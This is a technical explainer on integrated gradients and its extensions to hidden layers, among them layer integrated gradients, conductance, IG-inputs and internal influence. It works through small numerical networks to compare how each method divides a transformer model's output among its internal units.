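# Layer-Wise Integrated Gradients: Attributing a Model's Decision to Its Internal Layers

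## What attribution means and how integrated gradients works

Integrated gradients explains one output of a neural network by dividing it among the network's input numbers. Each input number receives a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to a known total. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Other researchers have since applied it to the layers inside a network to try to learn which layers drive a decision. Their versions give different results, and more than one is called "layer-wise integrated gradients". All of them build on the original method for inputs.

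### Layers and transformers

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using weights learned during training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. ReLU, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The new vector goes to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first vector holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The vectors in between are the network's hidden states.

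Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a vector for each token, called an embedding, and each layer then produces a new vector for each token, called a hidden state. BERT-base, the text model that Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) analyse in *LIG*, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Each layer therefore represents a 20-token sentence with 15,360 numbers.

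Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions. It has several attention heads (12 per layer in BERT-base), each of which computes weights over the positions and takes the weighted sum of their transformed hidden states. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

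Both blocks add their output to the hidden state and do not replace it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the step from layer ℓ − 1 to layer ℓ in two additions. For the hidden state h of one token these are:

h(mid) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output

h(ℓ) = h(mid) + MLP(h(mid))

The running sum is called the residual stream. The equations leave out normalization, a rescaling that keeps training stable. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, does not subtract the mean. Recent models normalize only the copy of the stream that enters each block, so the sum itself is not rescaled. BERT normalizes the sum after each addition, which changes the stream's scale twice per layer, so its last hidden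 state is not a plain sum of block outputs.

At the end of a language model, an unembedding matrix turns the last hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A classifier has a smaller output layer with one logit per class. An attribution method explains a single number, the target score, which can be a logit, a probability or the difference between two logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. The difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" measures how much more probable the model makes one than the other.

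### Why a plain gradient can mislead

An attribution is a number giving the share of the target score that comes from one part of the input or network. Sundararajan and colleagues define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a signal. They argue that people assign blame in much the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline may be a black picture for an image, or a set of all-zero embeddings for text. The choice of baseline affects every attribution, and it is harder to make inside the network, where no hidden state clearly corresponds to a black picture.

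Attribution is easy in a linear model. If the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂ and the input is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, then x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −2 relative to a baseline of zeros, for a total of 4. A deep network has no such fixed coefficients, but it has gradients. The gradient of the score with respect to an input number is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes a little. Multiplying each input number by its gradient gives a quick attribution called gradient × input.

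The trouble is that the gradient describes the network only at the input itself, and there the score may have stopped moving. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one variable and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 0 at the baseline, x = 0. It rises with slope 1 until x = 1, where it reaches 1. Beyond that point 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and f stays at 1. At the input, x = 2, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though the change in x caused the whole rise in f from 0 to 1.

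This flattening is usually called saturation, and it can happen in any network whose score levels off once the evidence is strong enough. For example, if a sentiment classifier gives a review a 99.9% probability of being positive, slightly changing any one word will barely change that probability, even if the word helped make the review positive. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore set a requirement called sensitivity, which the plain gradient fails. If the input and baseline differ in a single feature and the predictions differ too, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution.

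### The formula and its completeness

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along the whole way from the baseline to the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to the i-th input number is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the straight line between the baseline x′ and the input x. It is the baseline at α = 0, the halfway point at α = ½ and the input at α = 1. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the attribution multiplies it by the factor in front, which is how far the i-th number moves from the baseline to the input.

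In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2, so the point at α is 2α. The gradient of f is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full increase in f that the plain gradient missed.

A computer replaces the integral by a Riemann sum, which takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points:

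IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the sum is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 steps the result is 0.96, and with 101 steps it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

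They could check this because the correct total is known in advance. The attributions of integrated gradients add up to the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, follows from ordinary calculus. A small step along the path changes each input number a little, and the score changes by the sum of those small changes, each multiplied by its gradient. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in the score, which in the example is f(2) − f(0) = 1. If the attributions for a real network add up to a value far from the known total, the remedy is to raise m.

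Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients attributes the full 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. The Shapley–Shubik method, an older rule from economics for sharing costs, changes the inputs one at a time, averages over all possible orders, and attributes ½ to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is somewhat subjective.

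They did argue that integrated gradients has a special standing. They claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy a short list of requirements, including completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem from the study of cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the cost, but a network's score can fall when an input grows. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding a requirement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then gave four sets of requirements that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

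The mathematics is therefore sounder than it was in 2017, but its conclusions hold only for those who accept the requirements. In the discussion under Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post that defends using the method inside networks, one commenter argued that nobody needs completeness. The reply was that shares without any bound can hardly be called attributions.

### From words to embeddings

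A word can't change gradually into another word, so for text the formula works on embeddings. The path runs from the baseline embeddings to the actual ones for all tokens at once, and every entry of every embedding gets an attribution. In BERT-base, adding up the attributions of a token's 768 entries gives a score for that token, and the token scores still add up to the same total.

Sundararajan and colleagues used attribution scores to study a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. As expected, the words "how many" received high scores when the network predicted a number. The scores also showed that the word "charles" triggered predictions of a yes/no answer, a fault caused by an accident of the training data.

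In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) note that points on the straight line between a baseline embedding and a word's embedding can lie far from any real word. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may mean little. Sanyal and Ren instead bend the path so that it passes close to real words.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and ablation

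Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can be either one without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the model made the prediction, the judge is worse off than having no explanation.

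The "charles" finding is implausible as a reason, but it may still be faithful. Similarly, in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients marked parts of the leaf as well as the butterfly. A test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would treat the leaf as an error, although the network may well have used it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. They also regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses some information.

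The usual test is ablation, which means replacing a value in the input or inside the network and running the network again to see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the value's average over many inputs, or the value the network computes on another input. Ablation measures the effect of an intervention, whereas attribution divides up a total, so the two can differ without either being wrong. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, changing x₂ from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, although integrated gradients gave x₂ no share. Setting x₁ to 0 does the same. The two effects add up to twice the output because either ablation alone reduces it to 0. Someone who wants to know what would happen without x₂ needs the ablation, because the attribution would mislead them. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that integrated gradients can be unreliable in realistic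 settings for predicting how a model behaves when its input changes.

Ablation tests nonetheless show that integrated gradients often identifies words that affect the prediction. Sanyal and Ren removed the 20% of words with the highest scores from movie-review sentences and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell on average. A larger fall suggests more faithful scores.

| Model (movie-review sentences, SST2) | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Best path through real words |
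|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.310 |
| RoBERTa | 0.085 | 0.222 | 0.227 |
| BERT | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.292 |

The advantage over gradient × input does not always hold. For BERT on the longer reviews of the IMDB collection, the two falls were 0.107 and 0.102, and on a third set of reviews they were nearly equal.

Such figures need some caution because a sentence with words removed is an unusual input. The score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like it, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires attributions to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a set tolerance, and requires training to have covered the altered states. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained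 Information* (2026) identifies a separate flaw in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that assigns higher scores on average keeps more of the text and can do better for that reason alone.

### What scores for the input leave open

Even perfectly faithful input scores would not show where in the network the decision forms. When a model completes "The capital of Vietnam is" with "Hanoi", input scores may show that the word "Vietnam" mattered, but not whether the answer formed in an early layer or a late one. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) asks between which two layers the probability of the predicted token arises.

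Integrated gradients takes the target score from the final layer and attributes it to the input embeddings, at the opposite end of the network. The gradient passes through every layer on the way, but the formula doesn't give a separate attribution for any of them. In *Explainable AI*, Mersha and Kalita (2026) are right that the method provides input-level attributions, but they obscure this gap by adding, wrongly, that these are "typically computed only at the final layer". Attributing to the final layer would be a different calculation, with the last hidden state in place of the input.

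Input scores cannot show which layer of a network does the decisive computation. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks which give the same output for every input also receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside, and integrated gradients meets this requirement. If one network does the decisive computation in its second layer and another computes the same function but does it in its tenth, their input scores are therefore identical. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network". To score a layer, one has to include its hidden states in the formula, either in place of the input or as intermediate points that the input's effect passes through.

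## Integrating over a hidden layer as if it were the input

The simplest way to score a hidden layer is to treat it as if the network began there. Choose a layer and split the network F into two functions, H for everything from the input up to that layer and G for everything after it:

F(x) = G(H(x))

H(x) is the layer's hidden state, a vector h whose entries h₁, h₂ and so on are the layer's units. Integrated gradients needs only a function, a starting point and an end point, so it works on G as well as on F. The end point is the actual hidden state h, and the starting point is a baseline hidden state h′. The attribution to the j-th unit is:

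(hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂G(h′ + α(h − h′)) / ∂hⱼ] dα

Layer integrated gradients is the original formula with G in place of F and hidden states in place of inputs. Attributing a prediction to word embeddings is an example, since the network computes the embeddings from the words in its first step.

The target can be an internal value instead of the model's final output. Apollo Research uses integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in one layer affect features in the next. In that case, G outputs the value of a single feature in the later layer.

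### The calculation and Captum's version of it

The calculation has six steps:

1. Run the network on the actual input and record the layer's hidden state h.
2. Run it on the baseline input and record the same layer's hidden state h′.
3. Choose m values of α between 0 and 1 and compute the mixed state h′ + α(h − h′) for each.
4. For each mixed state, run the network again, overwrite the layer with that state, and let the later layers compute the target score from it.
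5. Take the gradient of each of these scores with respect to every unit of the layer, and average the gradients over the m runs.
6. Multiply each unit's average gradient by hⱼ − h′ⱼ.

The result is one score per unit.

Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, implements these steps in its LayerIntegratedGradients class. The class records the two hidden states and passes them to Captum's ordinary integrated gradients code as if they were inputs. It overwrites the layer's values using a hook, a function that PyTorch calls when the layer runs. By default, Captum uses 50 points, which it places and weights by the Gauss–Legendre rule instead of spacing them evenly.

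Two details of the code affect what the scores mean. The first is that Captum computes the baseline hidden state from a baseline input, which the user can supply. If the user supplies none, Captum sets the baseline input to zero. The resulting hidden state is usually not zero, because most layers add constants to their results.

In step 4, Captum runs the whole model on the actual input and replaces only the chosen layer's values. In a simple chain of layers this makes no difference, because everything after the chosen layer depends only on that layer. But connections that bypass the layer carry their actual values in every run, even when the layer is at its baseline.

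Captum can also score several layers at once, as long as none feeds into another. If one did, overwriting the later layer would discard the earlier layer's output, so the earlier layer could no longer affect the target score.

### When the scores add up to the change in the output

The completeness argument for inputs applies unchanged to G, so the scores of a layer's units add up to G(h) − G(h′). This equals F(x) − F(x′), the sum of the input attributions, if two conditions hold.

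The baseline hidden state must be the one that the baseline input produces, h′ = H(x′), so that G(h′) = F(x′). Setting the layer to zeros or to an average state instead makes the scores add up to G(h) minus the output for that artificial state, and there may be no input that produces that output.

The layer must also be a cut, a set of hidden values that every route from input to output passes through. In a transformer, the residual stream after a layer is a cut if it includes all token positions. The hidden state of a single token usually isn't, because information also travels through the other positions. The output of an attention or MLP block isn't a cut either, because the residual stream carries the block's input past it.

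A one-number version of an MLP block shows the problem. Suppose the block computes ReLU(x − 1) and the network adds this to x, so that F(x) = x + ReLU(x − 1). With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, F rises from 0 to 3. The block's output rises from 0 to 1 and enters the sum with a gradient of 1, so its attribution is 1. The other 2 comes from the x term, which bypasses the block. Captum can return the difference between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) as a check on the integration. Here that difference would be 1 − 3 = −2, and using more steps would not bring it closer to zero.

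A layer's scores still add up to the full change if any route around the layer carries the same values for the input and the baseline. For example, BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding. If the baseline sentence is as long as the actual one, the position embeddings are the same in both, so the scores of the word embeddings still add up to the full change.

### A network with two hidden units

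Even when the layer is a cut, the scores depend on how its units move from their baseline values to their actual ones. The following network has one input and two hidden units, and multiplies the two units to get its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), F = h₁·h₂

For the input x = 2, the hidden state is (2, 1) and the output is 2. For the baseline x = 0, the hidden state is (0, 0) and the output is 0. The scores should therefore add up to 2.

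On the straight line between the two hidden states, the point at α is (2α, α). The gradient of h₁·h₂ with respect to h₁ is h₂, which is α on this line and averages ½. The gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁, which is 2α and averages 1. Multiplying each average by the distance that the unit moves gives:

h₁: 2 × ½ = 1

h₂: 1 × 1 = 1

The total is 2, as completeness requires.

We now vary one unit at a time and leave the other at its actual value. While h₁ moves from 0 to 2, h₂ stays at 1, so the gradient is 1 throughout and the score is 2 × 1 = 2. While h₂ moves from 0 to 1, h₁ stays at 2, so the gradient is 2 and the score is 1 × 2 = 2. The total is 4, twice the change in the output, so completeness fails.

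Varying the units one at a time fails because it doesn't follow an unbroken path from the baseline to the actual state. It uses two separate lines, from (0, 1) to (2, 1) and from (2, 0) to (2, 1), and neither starts at the baseline (0, 0). Lundstrom and colleagues give a general formula for attribution along any path, straight or not. It multiplies a unit's gradient by the distance the unit moves in each small step, then adds up the results. The attributions are complete for every unbroken path between the baseline and the actual state.

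Moving one unit and then the other, without putting the first one back, does give an unbroken path. If h₁ moves first, the output stays at 0 until h₂ moves, so h₁ gets 0 and h₂ gets 2. In the opposite order, h₁ gets 2 and h₂ gets 0. Both results are complete, and their average is 1 and 1, which here matches the result from the straight-line path.

Each one-at-a-time score is exactly how much the output would fall if that unit alone returned to its baseline value, so the scores are ablation effects rather than shares of a total.

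### Which procedure IG-activations uses

Researchers who look for circuits, small sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour, call integration over hidden values IG-activations. The method comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which studies how two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, make verbs agree with their subjects. The paper's units are mostly features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once.

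Marks and colleagues compare pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the target score. They want to know how much this score would change if the model received "The teacher" but one unit took the value it has for "The teachers". Measuring this directly requires a separate run for every unit, so they estimate it by averaging gradients over N = 10 points between the unit's two values and multiplying the average by the difference between those values. An earlier version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), omits the factor 1/N from the formula, which would make every estimate ten times too large.

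The formula covers a single unit and doesn't specify what the layer's other units do while that one moves. Marks and colleagues write that units which don't depend on each other can be processed in parallel, and that the extra computation grows with N and with the number of successive stages in the network. They don't say that it grows with the number of units, as it would if each unit moved separately. That growth would be large, because their Pythia-70M autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the vectors they rewrite have entries, which at a width of 512 is 32,768 features for each block and token position. IG-activations therefore almost certainly moves all the units of a layer together along a straight line, and in the two-unit network it would give both units scores of size 1.

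Moving each unit separately would also make little sense, because the exact integral would equal the effect of replacing that unit, which a single run can measure without gradients.

Later papers have made this harder to see. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formula that explicitly sets one unit to its intermediate value and leaves the others unchanged. Taken literally, this is the one-at-a-time procedure and gives 2 and 2 in the example. But they built their experiments on the code of Marks and colleagues, and they report that integrated gradients takes 10 backward passes (each backward pass computes gradients). Their model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP block at every token position, far too many to move separately in so few passes. Their results are therefore probably straight-line scores, and a programmer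 who implemented the printed formula exactly would be using a different method.

IG-activations can therefore also miss the quantity Marks and colleagues set out to estimate. In the two-unit network, returning either unit to its baseline value lowers the output by 2, but IG-activations gives each unit a score of only 1. Attribution patching, which needs less computation because it uses only the gradient at the actual state, correctly gives 2 for both units. IG-activations is the more accurate of the two where the target score has levelled off.

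Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most parts of their models, but it gave values that were too small in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients came considerably closer there, so levelling off seems to cause more error in those parts than moving the units together does.

### Hidden states that no input produces

The main objection to layer integrated gradients is that the straight line can pass through hidden states that the network never reaches. In the two-unit network, this is true of every point on the line except its two ends. As x rises from 0 to 2, the real hidden state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The midpoint of the straight line is (1, ½), but the only input that makes h₁ equal to 1 is x = 1, which makes h₂ equal to 0.

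The gradients at these unreachable states can greatly change the scores. Suppose another network has the same two hidden units but computes its output as h₂·(h₂ + 1), without using h₁. When x is greater than 1, h₂ + 1 equals h₁, so the output is unchanged. For all other x, both networks give 0. The two networks thus have the same hidden state and output for every input, yet layer integrated gradients gives h₁ and h₂ scores of 1 and 1 in the original network and 0 and 2 in the other.

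This result is defensible, because the second network doesn't use h₁ and a method for looking inside networks should reflect that. In a large network, however, training doesn't determine how the later layers respond to states that never occur. The scores include the gradients at those states, even though they may be accidental.

Ablation has the same weakness. Setting h₁ to 0 while h₂ stays at 1 creates the state (0, 1), which no input produces either. Arora and colleagues note that setting units to zero may produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. Agreement between a layer score and an ablation test therefore does not fully answer the objection, because both may rely on unnatural states.

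Sanyal and Ren could keep their path close to the embeddings of real words, but a hidden layer has no comparable list of valid states. If the baseline is a second real sentence, the hidden states at both ends of the line come from actual inputs. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the hidden states at "The" are identical, because a left-to-right model computes them before it reaches the word that differs. At the later position, the line still passes through mixtures of a singular and a plural state, which the model may never produce. Conductance avoids these mixtures by interpolating the input and computing the hidden state from it, although the interpolated inputs may themselves be unnatural.

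## Measuring what flows through a layer as the input changes

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, the part of integrated gradients that flows through a hidden unit. At each small step of the input, the method multiplies the target score's gradient with respect to the unit by the change in the unit's activation, then adds up the products over all steps.

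### Splitting integrated gradients by the chain rule

Take the network F(x) = G(H(x)) again, with hidden units h₁, h₂ and so on, and suppose that the layer is a cut. An input number xᵢ can then affect the target score only through these units, and the chain rule of calculus splits its gradient into one term per unit:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂G/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Integrated gradients averages the left-hand side along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Treating a single term of the right-hand side in the same way gives the conductance of unit j for input i:

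Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ) × (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

These numbers form a table with one row per input number and one column per unit. For example, let h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ and F = h₁·h₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 2, and the table is:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
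| Conductance of the unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row sums to the input's ordinary attribution, and each column sums to the unit's total conductance, which is the unit's score. The entry for x₁ and h₂ is 0 because h₂ doesn't depend on x₁.

The single entries help show what a unit responds to. Dhamdhere and colleagues used them to draw pixel maps for the filters of an image classifier (a filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at every position of the image). One filter in an early layer responded to glare, and one in a middle layer responded to red areas. Straight-line integration over a hidden layer gives no such entries because it doesn't involve the input.

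Lundstrom and colleagues add up the entries for a patch of an image to find the units responsible for that patch's attributions. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they chose a patch around one light and removed the 1% of a layer's units with the highest sums. The attributions moved to the other light, and the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. When they removed the top 1% by total conductance instead, the attributions scattered and the confidence fell to 0.939. This is only one image, but it suggests that the entries contain information that is missing from the totals.

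### The path that the hidden units follow

Filling in the whole table takes a lot of computation because it requires the gradient of every unit with respect to every input number. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation didn't scale well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that the column totals can be computed without the table.

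Their proof starts from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is the rate at which the i-th input number changes as α grows. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral puts these rates next to the gradients ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ. By the chain rule, the sum of their products is the rate at which the unit itself changes:

Σᵢ (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = dhⱼ/dα

The total conductance of unit j is therefore:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα

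This is the general formula for attribution along a path, with the hidden layer in place of the input. Conductance thus differs from layer integrated gradients only in its path, using the curve that the hidden state follows as the input moves instead of the straight line between the curve's ends. If the network below the layer is linear, the curve is a straight line and the two methods agree. Both are complete when the layer is a cut.

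A computer can approximate the integral by a sum over m steps:

Cⱼ ≈ Σ (gradient for hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k − 1), summed over k = 1, …, m

Each step uses one forward pass to compute the hidden state and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all units in the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call this procedure Neuron Integrated Gradients. It takes about as much computation as integrated gradients for the input.

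The two-unit network from the previous section has h₁ = x, h₂ = ReLU(x − 1) and F = h₁·h₂, with x moving from 0 to 2. The gradient for h₁ is h₂, and the gradient for h₂ is h₁. Four steps give:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | Added to the score of h₁ | Added to the score of h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
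| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 |

Four steps are too few, so the sums of 0.75 and 1.75 are too high. With 100 steps they are 0.51 and 1.51. The exact integrals are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the full change in the output.

Layer integrated gradients gave both units a score of 1. Conductance gives h₁ less because h₂ stays at 0 for the first half of the path, so changes in h₁ have no effect there. It gives h₂ more because h₁ has already reached 1 when h₂ starts to move, so each step of h₂ changes the product more.

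Conductance reduces the problem of unnatural hidden states by evaluating gradients only at hidden states that real inputs produce, but its scores still depend on how the later layers would respond to other states. The gradient for h₁ is the effect of changing h₁ while h₂ stays fixed, and for x above 1 no input can do that. In the equivalent network that computes h₂·(h₂ + 1), the conductances are 0 and 2 instead of 0.5 and 1.5.

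### Averaging the gradient separately from the movement

Arora and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", but they note that recent benchmarks don't use it. One method that these benchmarks do use is IG-inputs, which Arora and colleagues trace to Hanna and colleagues (2024). It also moves the input and lets the hidden units follow. It then averages a unit's gradient over the whole path and multiplies the average by the unit's total change:

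IG-inputsⱼ = (hⱼ − h′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂hⱼ) dα

In the two-unit network, the gradient for h₁ averages 0.25 and h₁ changes by 2, so its score is 0.5, the same as its conductance. The gradient for h₂ averages 1 and h₂ changes by 1, so its score is 1, while its conductance is 1.5. The scores add up to 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the change in the output.

The missing 0.5 comes from the first half of the path, where h₂ does not change. Conductance therefore leaves out the small gradients there and uses only those from the second half, which average 1.5. IG-inputs averages the gradients over both halves. Arora and colleagues say that IG-inputs misspecifies the path integral because it ignores that a unit can change at different rates along the path.

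They consider IG-inputs a reasonable approximation if the unit's steps are roughly equal in size, as those of h₁ are. It is exact if the gradient is constant. The error is the covariance along the path between the unit's gradient and its speed, so uneven movement causes no error if the two are uncorrelated. IG-inputs is exact for word embeddings because they move at constant speed. The risk of error is greater for units that switch on partway along the path and for target scores that level off, because speed and gradient then both vary.

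The appendix of Arora and colleagues has two errors in its formulas for these methods. The sums for IG-inputs and IG-activations omit the factor 1/n, where n is the number of steps, as does the 2024 version of the paper by Marks and colleagues. The omission doesn't change the ranking of the units, but it invalidates any comparison with the change in the output. The integral given for conductance is actually the formula for IG-inputs, because it moves the unit in a straight line. The conductance sum on the next line is correct.

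### Influence instead of attribution

Internal influence leaves out the movement altogether and reports only the average gradient. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define it for any distribution of inputs, such as all pictures of cats. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare conductance with the special case in which the inputs lie evenly along the line from the baseline to the actual input. For the two-unit network this gives 0.25 and 1.0:

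| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Layer integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-inputs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Internal influence | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

The total of 1.25 has no particular meaning because influence is a rate. If someone measured h₁ in units half as large, its values would double and its influence would halve, but its conductance would stay the same.

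Influence can even have the opposite sign from conductance. Suppose a network computes y = −x and returns y. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, so the conductance of y is −1, while its influence is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this disagreement in sign "highly undesirable", but both values are right for what they measure. Influence measures the effect that raising y would have on the output, while conductance measures the effect y had as x rose.

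Leino and colleagues defend their measure on these grounds and reject the demand that influences add up to the change in the output. They point out that even some measures of attribution lack this property, called completeness. The theory of voting power has two well-known indices, one complete and one not, and Straffin showed that the right choice between them depends on how independently the voters act.

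Leino and colleagues also have their own axioms. In a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. The measure may depend only on the model's gradients at inputs in the chosen distribution, because a network behaves unpredictably elsewhere. If the distribution is a mixture, the measure must weight each part by its share. They proved that the average gradient is the only measure for inputs that meets these conditions, and extended the result to hidden units by adding two more axioms. Their dispute with Dhamdhere and colleagues is therefore about what to measure, which mathematics can't settle.

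Their experiments show that influence can be useful. In VGG16, an image classifier, they averaged the gradients over the images of one class and kept only the most influential of the 4,096 neurons in one layer, setting the others to zero. With fewer than a quarter of the neurons left, the network recognized 71% of chainsaws, up from 14%, and 75% of sloth bears, up from 36%, with no false positives. Choosing the neurons by activation instead gave 21% and 44%. For both methods, they picked the number of neurons that gave the best result, which inflates the absolute figures more than the difference between the methods.

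### What the axioms establish

In the conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) added an argument from axioms for conductance. The first three axioms are completeness and two conditions on G, the part of the network above the layer:

- Linearity: if G is a weighted sum of two functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Insensitivity: a unit whose gradient is zero everywhere gets an attribution of zero.

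Any method satisfying these axioms is a weighted average of path methods (their Theorem 1). The paths may depend on the input, the baseline and the lower part of the network, but not on G. The proof covers hidden values on a bounded grid, where differences between neighbouring points replace gradients. Linearity and insensitivity force each attribution to be a weighted sum of these differences. Completeness then makes the weights behave like a flow from the baseline state to the actual state, and any such flow splits into paths.

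The theorem excludes internal influence and gradient × activation because they aren't complete, but it allows layer integrated gradients, whose straight line is also a path. To exclude that method too, Dhamdhere and colleagues need a fourth axiom, partition consistency. It requires that if the units fall into groups that each depend on a separate group of inputs, each group of units receives the same total attribution as its inputs.

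In one example, h₁ = x₁², h₂ = x₂ and G = √h₁ × h₂, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. For these inputs the network computes x₁·x₂, and integrated gradients gives each input ½. Since h₁ depends only on x₁ and h₂ only on x₂, each unit should also get ½. But integrating along the straight line between the hidden states gives ⅓ to h₁ and ⅔ to h₂. The paper prints ⅔ for h₁ because it drops a factor of ½, but either value breaks the axiom. Conductance gives each unit ½.

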